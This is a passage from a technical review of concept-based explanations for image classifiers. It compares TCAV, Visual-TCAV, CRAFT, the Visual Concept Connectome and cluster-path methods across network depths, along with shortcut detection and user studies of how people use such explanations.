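FaCT can trace a late concept back to an early one because its designers built the network for that purpose. Most classifiers in use are trained in the ordinary way, so researchers have to work out what the middle layers contribute after training. They have tried several methods since 2018 and agree fairly well on what these layers contain, but it is much less clear how the classifier uses that information to make its decision.

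### Colours at every depth, objects near the end

TCAV finds each concept with a linear classifier. Kim and colleagues tested these classifiers on a held-out set a third the size of the training set, and used their accuracy as a rough indication of where a network learns a concept. Accuracy was high at every layer for colours, but rose towards the end of the network for more complex concepts such as objects and people.

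The finding about objects fits the usual progression from simple to complex features. The finding about colours is more relevant here because it suggests that the last layers still contain colour information. An explanation based on those layers could therefore involve colour, as some of FaCT's late concepts do.

An analyst may be able to read a concept from a layer even if the network does not use it to make its decision. For example, redness may be readable in a network that recognises balls by their roundness. A linear classifier could separate red pictures from blue ones using the raw pixels, so its high accuracy for colour in block 1 only means that the network has not yet discarded colour.

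The TCAV score comes closer to measuring use, because it records whether a small step towards the concept would raise the logit. In GoogLeNet, stripes already influenced the class "zebra" in earlier layers, whereas the influence of a racial concept on the class "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. However, the score counts only the direction of the change. It is 1.0 whether a step towards stripes raises the logit by 0.001 or by 10 in every zebra picture.

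### Visual-TCAV measures the size of the effect

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) replaces this count with an amount, the concept's attribution. The method applies integrated gradients to a layer's feature map instead of the pixels, starting from a map of zeros. This divides the change in the logit among all the numbers in the map. The method keeps the positive shares and scales them so that they add up to 1 for the leading class. It then weights each share by how well its channel and position match the concept, and adds up the weighted shares to get the attribution.

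De Santis and colleagues calculated attributions for the last seven layers of three networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet50V2, and averaged them over 200 pictures per class. Attributions mostly rose with depth and were usually highest at the last layer. The concepts "dimples" and "spherical" for golf balls were exceptions because they had a greater effect in earlier layers of some networks. One network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

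The shares for the leading class add up to 1 at every layer, so a low attribution for "spotted" in an early layer means that most of the evidence there is in channels that don't match the concept. The rise with depth therefore does not mean that early layers matter less. The spots may exist in early layers only as edges and dark patches, which later layers combine. The attributions of different concepts can also overlap, so they do not divide up the decision as FaCT's contributions do.

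To check the method, De Santis and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a tag, a coloured square containing a letter, to between 0% and 100% of the pictures, with a different colour and letter for each class. They then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong tag. If accuracy stayed high, the network relied on the object, and if accuracy collapsed, it relied on the tag.

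The attributions matched these results closely. In the network trained on fully tagged pictures, the zebra tag had an attribution of almost zero, although it appeared in every zebra picture. That network had learned to predict "zebra" whenever the other two tags were missing. TCAV scores, by contrast, stayed high for both objects and tags in most of the networks trained with tags, even where accuracy showed that one mattered much more than the other. De Santis and colleagues ran this check only at the last convolutional layer, so it gives less support to the attributions from earlier layers.

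### CRAFT splits an unclear concept at an earlier layer

To find concepts without an analyst's help, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, cut pictures of one class into crops, record the averaged activations of each crop at a late layer, and arrange them in a table A with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as

A ≈ U × W,

where each row of W is a concept and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. In one example, a ResNet50 mistook a photograph of an astronaut on the moon for a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

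Concepts from late layers can be hard to name because a network gradually merges the features of each class before separating the classes. CRAFT recursively splits an unclear concept into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the class "parachute", where one late concept splits into three, and one of those splits again.

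A user study tested whether the sub-concepts were clearer to people. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Then they saw a single crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept.

| Task | Machine-learning experts (36) | Other participants (37) |
|---|---|---|
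| Found the odd crop, original concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop, sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the first task was statistically significant only for the non-experts. Both groups of participants showed a clear preference, but it may not be due to the earlier layer. Splitting any large set of crops into smaller sets tends to make each one more uniform, so a fairer comparison would split the same concept again at the same layer.

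CRAFT also does not measure how much a sub-concept contributes to the concept above it. If every crop with a parachute also contains sky, the earlier layer may yield a "blue" sub-concept even if the later layer's parachute concept does not depend on blue.

### The Visual Concept Connectome estimates the missing links

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, try to measure how much concepts in earlier layers contribute to concepts in later ones. They start at the last layer and divide each picture into regions with similar features, then divide those regions further at each earlier layer. They pass every region through the network on a blank background and group the resulting features into concepts. To link an early concept to a later one, they take the later concept's regions and move their early-layer features slightly in the direction of the early concept.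 The link score is the share of regions whose later-layer features then move closer to the centre of the later concept.

In a VGG16's graph for the class "tow truck", oriented patterns and brown in the first layer feed a concept of green and brown orientation in the second. Deeper in the network, wheels and patches of asphalt combine into "wheel on the road". The last layer has one concept for the truck and another for its surroundings, and both strongly influence the class score.

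For a ResNet50, Kowal and colleagues give the following averages. They calculated the concept counts and link scores over 50 ImageNet classes.

| End of | Concepts per class | Region size (share of picture) | Link score to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 10.4 | 4.2% | 0.41 |
| Block 2 | 8.0 | 11.9% | 0.55 |
| Block 3 | 5.1 | 23.9% | 0.48 |
| Block 4 | 3.0 | 47.9% | 0.92 |

An explanation made from the last layer with this method would have only about three concepts, each covering almost half the picture. Lower layers would add considerable detail. However, the method probably contributes to this pattern, because it obtains the lower-layer regions by dividing the higher-layer ones.

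Kowal and colleagues describe the early concepts as more numerous but more weakly connected. A link score of 0.5 means no consistent effect, so the average of 0.41 after block 1 probably mixes links that promote a later concept with links that suppress it. It can't simply mean weak support for the concepts in block 2. Like TCAV scores, link scores ignore the size of the effect.

They also tested whether the network relies on the concepts. They chose one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the features. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, which is direct evidence that the concepts correspond to something the network uses. Because they suppressed concepts in all four layers together, the experiment doesn't show what each layer contributes. It also doesn't test individual links between concepts, which would require, for example,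 suppressing "wheel" and checking whether "wheel on the road" weakens.

Analysts can also use their method to examine mistakes. When a ResNet50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, its features for the wheels and handlebars were close to tricycle concepts, but from block 2 through block 4, those for the background and collapsible hood were close to rickshaw concepts. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the hood may have caused the error. The lower layers show how early the hood began to resemble a rickshaw's, but an analyst looking only at block 4 would also have found this resemblance. Removing the hood from the picture would test the cause more directly.

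A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics processor, and a graph of every layer takes about 36 hours.

### Predicting the output from clusters

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) make the strongest numerical argument for including earlier layers. They group the activations at several layers with k-means, which assigns each picture to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. A picture's path is the list of clusters it falls into, such as 4, 0, 0, 2. To test how well the path represents the decision, they train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the network's answer from the path alone.

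For a network that sorts celebrity photographs into five hair categories, the random forest agreed with the network at these rates:

| Clusters available to the random forest | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Intermediate layers only | 78% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 clusters in the final layer | About 90% |

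Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the intermediate layers provide considerable information about the network's decisions. The gain from 71% to 81% arises because five clusters are a coarse summary of the final layer. They discard information that the layer holds, and the earlier clusters can replace some of it. The gain is therefore consistent with the screening-off argument, in which the score depends on earlier layers only through the final one.

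Suppose the final layer produces a single number, and the network answers "blond" whenever that number is above 3. With two clusters, k-means divides six pictures like this:

| Picture | Final-layer value | Network's answer | Final cluster | Earlier cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Not blond | Low | Dark background |
| 2 | 1 | Not blond | Low | Dark background |
| 3 | 4 | Blond | Low | Warm background |
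| 4 | 9 | Blond | High | Dark background |
| 5 | 10 | Blond | High | Warm background |
| 6 | 11 | Blond | High | Warm background |

The best rule that uses only the final cluster is "low means not blond", which agrees with the network on five of the six pictures and gets picture 3 wrong. Adding the earlier cluster fixes this error, because picture 3 is the only one that is both low and warm. However, the final value already determined all six answers. A third cluster in the final layer would fix the error without any earlier layer, by putting picture 3 in its own group.

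The real results fit this explanation, since agreement rose from 81% to about 90% as Kroeger and Bindschaedler added clusters to the final layer. A fairer test of the earlier layers would give the final layer alone as many categories as the full path. The method also leaves out the earliest convolutional layers, so even the 10-point gain is not evidence about edges or simple colour filters.

Clusters from earlier layers can make a coarse explanation more informative. A user who sees only five groups from the final layer misses much of what it contains, and a second list of groups from an earlier layer may be easier to understand than a finer division of the first. This is a reason to show users several layers, but it doesn't mean that the decision bypasses the last one.

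### Finer maps, less accurate concepts

Boubekki and Clemmensen, who proved that an ordinary classifier's weights can serve as prototypes, also apply k-means to the combined feature maps of several blocks. They enlarge the maps to a common size and join them, so that each position has one list of channel values from all the blocks. They compute several prototypes per class, assign every position to the nearest prototype, and predict the class whose prototypes receive the most positions. Colouring each position by its prototype gives a map of the picture, which is finer when earlier blocks are included.

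Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) developed this way of combining blocks in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*. They used a ResNet50 and trained a random forest to predict the class from the share of each concept in the picture. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on the true labels.

| Network | Concepts from | STL10 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Original classifier, no concepts | 86.1% | 79.1% |
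| ResNet34 | Block 4 | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| ResNet34 | Blocks 2 to 4 | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ResNet50 | Original classifier, no concepts | 87.6% | 56.8% |
| ResNet50 | Block 4 | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| ResNet50 | Blocks 3 and 4 | 89.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet50 | Blocks 2 to 4 | 86.2% | 54.6% |

For the ResNet34, adding blocks 2 and 3 reduced performance by 7.6 percentage points on STL10 and 22.4 on birds. For the ResNet50, adding block 3 improved performance, but also adding block 2 reduced it. Both papers attribute the losses to the shallower features being less specific to the class.

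Part of the loss may come from how the method weights the blocks. It scales each block's features to the same length and then divides them by the block's number of channels. In a ResNet34, block 4 has 512 channels and block 2 has 128, so the same relative difference is four times as large in block 2. K-means sums squared distances, so that difference counts 16 times as much. The prototypes therefore depend heavily on block 2, which is the least informative about the class.

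An experiment by Boubekki and colleagues supports this explanation. When they left out the division by the number of channels, the accuracy of concepts from blocks 2 to 4 of the ResNet50 rose from 86.2% to 90.2% on STL10, slightly above the 90.0% for blocks 3 and 4 without the division. The result may not carry over to the ResNet34 or to birds, but it suggests that the drop to 77.9% is only weak evidence that earlier blocks are bad for concept explanations in general.

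The gains need similar caution. On birds, the random forest classified 66.0% of pictures correctly and the ResNet50 56.8%, so the two must disagree on at least 9.2% of them. The random forest extracted information about the species that the network's head did not use well, so it is better understood as a new classifier built on the old encoder than as an explanation of the old classifier.

The finer maps follow the outlines of objects more closely. Boubekki and colleagues gave every region in a ResNet18's maps the best-fitting object label and compared the result with outlines drawn by people. The labels were correct for 76.3% of pixels with block 4 alone, 81.0% with blocks 3 and 4, and 93.5% with blocks 2 to 4. They note that smaller regions have an advantage in this test because each one can receive its own label.

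### Did the lower layers reveal shortcuts that the last layer missed?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but not elsewhere. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), shortcuts in images often rely on low-level signals such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks. Early layers therefore seem a natural place to look for them. A shortcut that appeared there but not in a good last-layer explanation would strongly support Wang and colleagues' complaint, but none of the following cases is a clear example.

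Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a shortcut in pictures of cats and dogs. Most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. Their network was right for 96.5% of such pictures, but for only 54% when the patch colours were random. Nearly all of the 10,000 pictures they clustered followed one of three paths:

| Path | Pictures | Animals | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4,578 | 4,526 dogs, 52 cats | 4,576 blue |
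| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 cats, 41 dogs | 4,567 red |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 847 | 431 dogs, 416 cats | Mixed colours |

The paths show the shortcut very clearly, but the earlier layers were not needed to find it. The last number differs in each path, so the final layer's clusters alone would have shown the same three groups. Pixel heatmaps also placed almost all the importance inside the red and blue patches.

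The Visual-TCAV experiment with coloured tags leads to the same conclusion, because De Santis and colleagues detected the networks' reliance on the tags at the last convolutional layer. The researchers already knew about the tags and supplied pictures of them as a concept, which made the task easier than finding an unknown shortcut.

The hair classifier is a better example of what the lower layers add. Two paths for blond hair differed only in the first clustered layer. One contained mostly dark-blond women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond. The other contained platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the pictures shown. The final layer put both groups in the same one of its five clusters, and only the first clustered layer separated the pictures with the suspicious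 background colour.

Even so, CRAFT also ranked warm, yellow and pink hues as important for blond hair in the same network. More clusters in the final layer might have separated the two groups too. Kroeger and Bindschaedler judged the cue by looking at pictures, so they would need to change the backgrounds to show that warm colours caused the errors.

Boubekki and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays after adding a watermark, a small black box, to every healthy picture. In the two test pictures they show, a single concept covered an area much larger than the box, while the lungs remained mostly intact in the other concepts. Networks trained without the boxes didn't respond this way. The maps combined blocks 3 and 4, with no map from block 4 alone for comparison, so block 4 might have been enough to show this response. The method also ignores the classification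 head, so the maps show that the encoder responded strongly to the box but not how much the box affected the diagnosis.

### Where shortcuts form

Even if the last layer is enough to detect a shortcut, earlier layers may be needed to understand how it arose. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained one network on clean pictures and another on pictures with a shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that matched the class. They also trained mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean pictures and others from pictures with the shortcut. They tested all the networks on clean pictures.

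Suppose the clean network misclassifies 10% of pictures and the shortcut network misclassifies 40%. If a clean encoder with a head trained on the shortcut pictures misclassifies 20%, the shortcut network's encoder accounts for the other 20 points of that network's error. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this spurious feature encoding. If the shortcut network's encoder with a new head trained on clean pictures still misclassifies 25%, the 15 points above the clean network's error come from useful information the encoder has lost. They call this core feature forgetting.

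Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four kinds of network, including a ResNet-18, into six blocks each and used three datasets. In the detailed results for the digit shortcut, no single block accounted for the whole rise in error, and other settings showed similar patterns. Shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut, and deep layers to forgetting the useful features. This is stronger evidence than reading a trained network's activations, because they changed what each block learned and measured the effect on errors. However, the pattern varied considerably between datasets and networks, so the location of one shortcut is a poor guide to the location of another.

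If a network's deep layers have discarded the useful features, a new head cannot recover them from the last map, however accurately an explanation describes that map, so a repair has to involve earlier layers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tried this during training. They first trained a teacher network on a small set of medical images without the shortcut. They then trained a second network on a large set with the shortcut, pushing its predictions at several depths towards the teacher's. This reduced reliance on the shortcut significantly more than matching the final layer alone. They also found that shortcuts spread across the whole image affect the layers differently from shortcuts confined to one spot, which could help developers choose which layers to correct.

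## User studies: whether people can use lower-level explanations

Wang and colleagues also claimed that explanations without the lower levels are not useful. Testing this claim requires experiments with people. A few studies cover lower layers, but most of the evidence about what people can do with an explanation comes from studies of the last feature map.

### Ratings of early and late concepts

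The study closest to the claim tested FaCT, the classifier whose concepts add up to the score at every depth. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues randomly picked 100 early and 100 late concepts from a DenseNet-121 and compared them with 30 early and 30 late single channels. For each concept or channel, they showed the ten pictures that activated it most. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable and consistent each set was, from 1 to 5. Each FaCT concept was shown with and without heatmaps of the pixels that had activated it, but no volunteer saw both versions.

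The volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than single channels at both depths. Heatmaps helped most with early concepts, adding about 0.5 points on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points and one for a type of background gained 3.0. The larger benefit for early concepts is plausible because ten pictures of unrelated objects may all contain the same small curve, and a viewer is unlikely to notice it unless a heatmap marks it.

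However, the gain of 0.5 points may be an overestimate. The published comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and with 38 volunteers in ten groups, each version had only about four raters. Selecting concepts with low ratings without heatmaps favours those that were rated low by chance. For example, a concept that would average 3 with a large audience, with or without heatmaps, might get 2, 2, 3 and 3 from four volunteers, an average of 2.5, and 3 from each of four others. It would appear to gain half a point although the heatmaps did nothing. The gains of 2.5 and 3.0 are also the largest among 100 early concepts, so chance probably contributed to them.

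The volunteers also didn't have to name a concept or use it to predict the classifier's output, so someone who mistook the curve for "crockery" could still have given it a 5.

### Confidence and understanding

Other studies have found that people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts from six vision transformers with 377 participants. Some participants saw examples of a concept and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new picture. Others described the concept in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. DINOv2's concepts produced the highest average confidence, 3.68, but the lowest clicking score, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. An ordinary supervised transformer of the same size scored 86, with an average confidence of 3.61.

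Colin and colleagues used only the last layer of each model, but their clicking test could show whether people understand FaCT's early concepts. An earlier, larger experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), covered 767 units from many layers of nine models, including lower layers. More than 1,900 participants saw some pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for a ResNet-50.

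That figure overstates how much participants understood. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly in 60% of trials, because they could rule out the wrong answer from the weakly activating pictures.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares single neurons with directions found by concept methods such as sparse autoencoders. The 2024 version, *Local vs distributed representations*, reports that 560 participants found the directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. Concept methods may therefore help less in early layers, although FaCT's volunteers saw a clear advantage there too.

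### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Several studies have asked people to complete tasks using explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 participants to test two kinds of heatmap and two prototype networks. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

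| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The last column covers only pictures that the network classified correctly. When the network was wrong, participants found the correct class in 26.4% of cases with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, compared with 25% for random guessing.

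BagNet's result is the most surprising because its explanation is exact. The network adds up the values in each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total, so participants could identify its prediction by picking the strongest of four heatmaps. They did so for 50.4% of correct predictions and 30.0% of wrong ones. BagNet had the best overall score on the synthetic birds. A faithful explanation can evidently be of little use for a particular task if people can't see the difference between heatmaps that determines the answer.

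Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their results. They still liked having explanations, and would have given them up only for a model that was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk ones.

Some of the poor results for prototypes may be due to how the HIVE study presented them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which many prototype networks use to classify images. But showing all of ProtoPNet's numbers would have made an already complicated explanation longer.

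These results support part of Wang and colleagues' complaint, since the explanations often failed to help people, but they don't show that lower layers would have helped. For example, adding a row of colour concepts under BagNet's heatmaps would not make the heatmaps easier to compare by eye.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

A stricter test is whether people can predict a classifier's answers to new pictures. Participants first study pictures with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predict its answers to new pictures without explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the benefit as

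utility = share correct with explanations − share correct without.

Fel, Picard and colleagues used this test for CRAFT but divided the two shares instead of subtracting them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 465 participants. Their method explains the features that enter the final linear layer. It adds up the largest contributions until they reproduce the prediction, then blurs parts of the image to find which region each feature depends on.

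In both studies, participants had to discover the bias that one classifier used to separate huskies from wolves. The percentages are averages over three sessions.

| Study | Explanation | Correct without | Correct with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel, Picard and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Fel, Picard and colleagues | CRAFT | 61.6% | 94.5% | 1.53 |
| Geng and colleagues | CRAFT | 68.2% | 60.5% | 0.89 |
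| Geng and colleagues | VisionLogic | 68.2% | 85.3% | 1.25 |

In these experiments, explanations from late in the network helped people find a bias. VisionLogic's advantage over both CRAFT and no explanation was statistically significant. The statement by Wang and colleagues is therefore too strong if it means that such explanations are useless.

CRAFT raised participants' performance by 33 percentage points in one study and lowered it by 8 in the other, and these results are hard to reconcile. Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets and ran all the methods again, so the images, settings and participants may all have contributed to the difference. A single user study, including FaCT's, is weak evidence about a method.

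Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested CRAFT without the heatmaps that locate each concept, and its ratio fell from 1.53 to 1.38. This fits the ratings from the FaCT volunteers, who preferred heatmaps, and it shows that heatmaps also improved performance.

In both studies, people shown any of the explanations did no better than people shown none at predicting how a classifier would tell kit foxes from red foxes, a task that tests whether people understand the classifier's failures. Relative to the group without explanations, people scored 0.87 with CRAFT and 0.98 with VisionLogic. Concepts for fur colour or texture might help with such similar animals, but neither study compared concepts from different layers.

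Explanations should also be compared with showing people examples. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 240 participants tried to identify which attributes of synthetic pictures a model relied on. Those who looked at pictures alongside the model's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations.

### Recognising a bad reason

A lower-level explanation might show that a classifier relies on a brown background, but the user still has to recognise this as a fault. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 participants and a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was presumably using the background, which was irrelevant to the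 danger.

Participants had watched a video warning them that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures. Their ratings of the AI's performance still did not differ significantly between when the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) and when it varied (53.6). Fourteen participants clearly preferred the same background, five clearly preferred varied backgrounds, and the other 40 showed no clear preference.

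This test may have been harder than one using a good lower-level explanation, because participants had to notice a repeated background in whole scenes that also showed people and tracks. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept explanations did help people detect biases, but note that those explanations usually isolated a single feature, such as a watermark. A concept that shows only brown patches would be easier to notice, though users could still consider brown a good reason for the classification.

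The instructions in such studies can also affect which faults people look for. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) has users remove misleading concepts from two interpretable classifiers. For PIP-Net, the instruction is to mark concepts that don't focus on the correct object. Users following this rule would mark a concept that focuses on the snow behind a wolf, but not one that recognises balls by their red colour, because the colour is on the ball.

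### How many concepts people can handle

Adding levels makes an explanation longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much harder longer explanations are for people to use. Each of 125 participants saw a scene classifier explained with 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, or with ten example pictures per class. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in a new picture. The software then added up the scores of the marked concepts for each of four classes, and the class with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction of the classifier's answer.

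| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The study used only pictures for which the explanation gave the classifier's actual answer if every concept was marked correctly. Participants would therefore have scored 100% with perfect recognition, and their errors came from missing concepts or marking ones that weren't there.

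Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. When participants were asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. But this limit reflects preferences and effort more than performance, since predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. The software also did the adding up, which users of a real explanation may have to do in their heads. Developers looking for a fault might accept a longer list than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

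Explanations at several levels can easily exceed the limit. MCPNet has 120 prototypes with a ResNet50, and FaCT can have hundreds of active concepts in an early layer. The Visual Concept Connectome stays within the limit, with an average of 26.5 concepts per class over the four blocks of a ResNet50. However, its graph also links concepts in neighbouring blocks, and with those averages there could be about 140 links.

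Showing only the few strongest concepts at each level would help, but the omitted ones might matter. It may be better to show the last layer's concepts first and let users open the lower levels of any they don't understand, much as CRAFT splits unclear concepts. A user who opened one of eight concepts and found four sub-concepts would have 12 items to read.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared last-layer and multi-level explanations of the same classifier on the same task. FaCT's volunteers rated early and late concepts separately. CRAFT's participants judged whether sub-concepts from an earlier layer were more coherent, but not whether they helped to predict the classifier's answers. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 participants to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, which tests only whether they recognise the concept.

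The comparison could use classifiers with known habits, like the pair that recognises red balls by colour or by shape. Participants would study red balls with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predict its answers for blue balls and red cubes without one. Five groups would be enough:

| Group | Material in the study phase |
|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation |
| 2 | 16 concepts from the last layer |
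| 3 | 8 concepts from the last layer and 8 from lower layers |
| 4 | As group 3, but with lower-layer concepts from an unrelated classifier |
| 5 | Edited pictures with the classifier's answers |

The most important comparison is between groups 2 and 3. Both see the same number of concepts, so group 3 can't do better just by having more information. Group 4 would show whether extra material helps merely by making people pay attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar control, in which uninformative heatmaps led to worse predictions than no explanation. Group 5 would test whether a few edited pictures are enough without any concepts.

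Each group should see both kinds of classifier. The lists should also show how much each lower-layer concept affects the score, because just seeing "red" listed could mislead people about the classifier that uses shape. If group 3 did better on the colour classifier but worse on the shape classifier, the lower-layer concepts would only have made people more inclined to suspect colour.

The study would need more people than most earlier ones. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, each group needs about 90 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. That makes 450 people in total, slightly fewer than in the VisionLogic study. Paying each participant $2.95, as Colin and colleagues did for 10 to 13 minutes, would cost about $1,300.

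## How explanations at intermediate layers can be tested

The five-group study would need accurate lists of how much each lower-layer concept affects the score. At the last feature map, researchers can check such a list against a linear head. But many layers between block 2 and the output set negative values to zero, so that path is not linear and SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's measure, does not apply.

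### Two concepts that work only together

Suppose the layers after block 2 respond to brown and to fine streaks only when a picture contains both. If a is the strength of brown and b the strength of the streaks, the output is

f(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1).

A picture with a = b = 1 has an output of 1. Deleting brown lowers it to max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and so does deleting the streaks. The two drops therefore add up to 2.

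Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff, avoid this double counting. A concept's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the concepts. Brown contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its value is 0.5. The streaks also have a value of 0.5.

| Measure | Brown | Streaks | Sum | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
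| Drop after deletion | 1 | 1 | 2 | The other concept stays in place |
| Output from the concept alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | The other concept is absent |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Every order counts equally |

All three measures also depend on taking a strength of zero to mean "absent". If brown has a strength of 0.5 in a typical picture, a tester might delete it by setting its strength to 0.5 instead of zero. The output then falls only to 0.5, and the two drops add up to exactly 1.

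This function cannot be written as a sum with fixed weights. A rule of the form c + αa + βb has to give 0 for a picture with neither concept, so c is 0. It also has to give 0 for brown alone and for streaks alone, so α and β are 0. The rule then gives 0 for the picture with both concepts, where the correct output is 1. The Shapley values for that picture do add up to the correct output, but anyone who used them to predict the output without brown would expect 0.5, when the actual output is 0.

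Deletion can also make important concepts look irrelevant. If the output is the larger of two concepts' values, a and b, and these are equal in a picture, deleting either one alone leaves the output unchanged, even though the output depends entirely on both.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for two kinds of minimal concept set instead of dividing up the output. One guarantees the prediction as long as its concepts stay unchanged, and the other is enough to alter the prediction when its concepts change. If any output above zero means "bear", keeping that answer requires both brown and streaks, and changing either one can change it. This describes the example better than any pair of numbers, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

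Interactions like these also occur in real classifiers. Tsoy and Konstantinov estimated how much each block contributed by itself when networks learned a watermark shortcut. The blocks' contributions to encoding the shortcut generally added up to more than 100%, except in a VGG-11, while their contributions to forgetting useful features added up to less than 100%. These figures describe the training of blocks, not the concepts in one picture, but they suggest that adding up separate contributions can give a badly wrong total.

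### Why TraNCE's scores fall at shallower layers

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, compared the faithfulness of concepts at several depths. They replaced the usual matrix factorisation with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can rebuild features from concepts in a non-linear way. They then compared the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt features with its original predictions:

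Faith = ½ × (fidelity + coherence).

Fidelity falls as the average difference between the original and rebuilt predictions grows. Coherence measures how consistently the two sets vary together, regardless of their scale. If every rebuilt prediction were half the original, fidelity would be 50% and coherence 100%, giving a Faith score of 75%.

Akpudo and colleagues measured a Faith of 98.9% for Australian kelpies and 99.1% for Chihuahuas, using 32 concepts at the end of a ResNet50. They then tested 8, 16, 24 and 32 concepts at that layer and at three shallower ones, and did the same for an InceptionV3. The scores fell at the shallower layers, and adding concepts helped only marginally. They conclude that deeper layers produce better concepts because their features are better and more discriminative.

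That may be right, but the features of shallower layers may simply be harder to rebuild. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, measured the relative error of rebuilt features in a ResNet50, where zero is perfect and 1 is no better than replacing the features with zeros:

| Position in the network | K-means | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
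| Block 1, second unit | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Block 2, third unit | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
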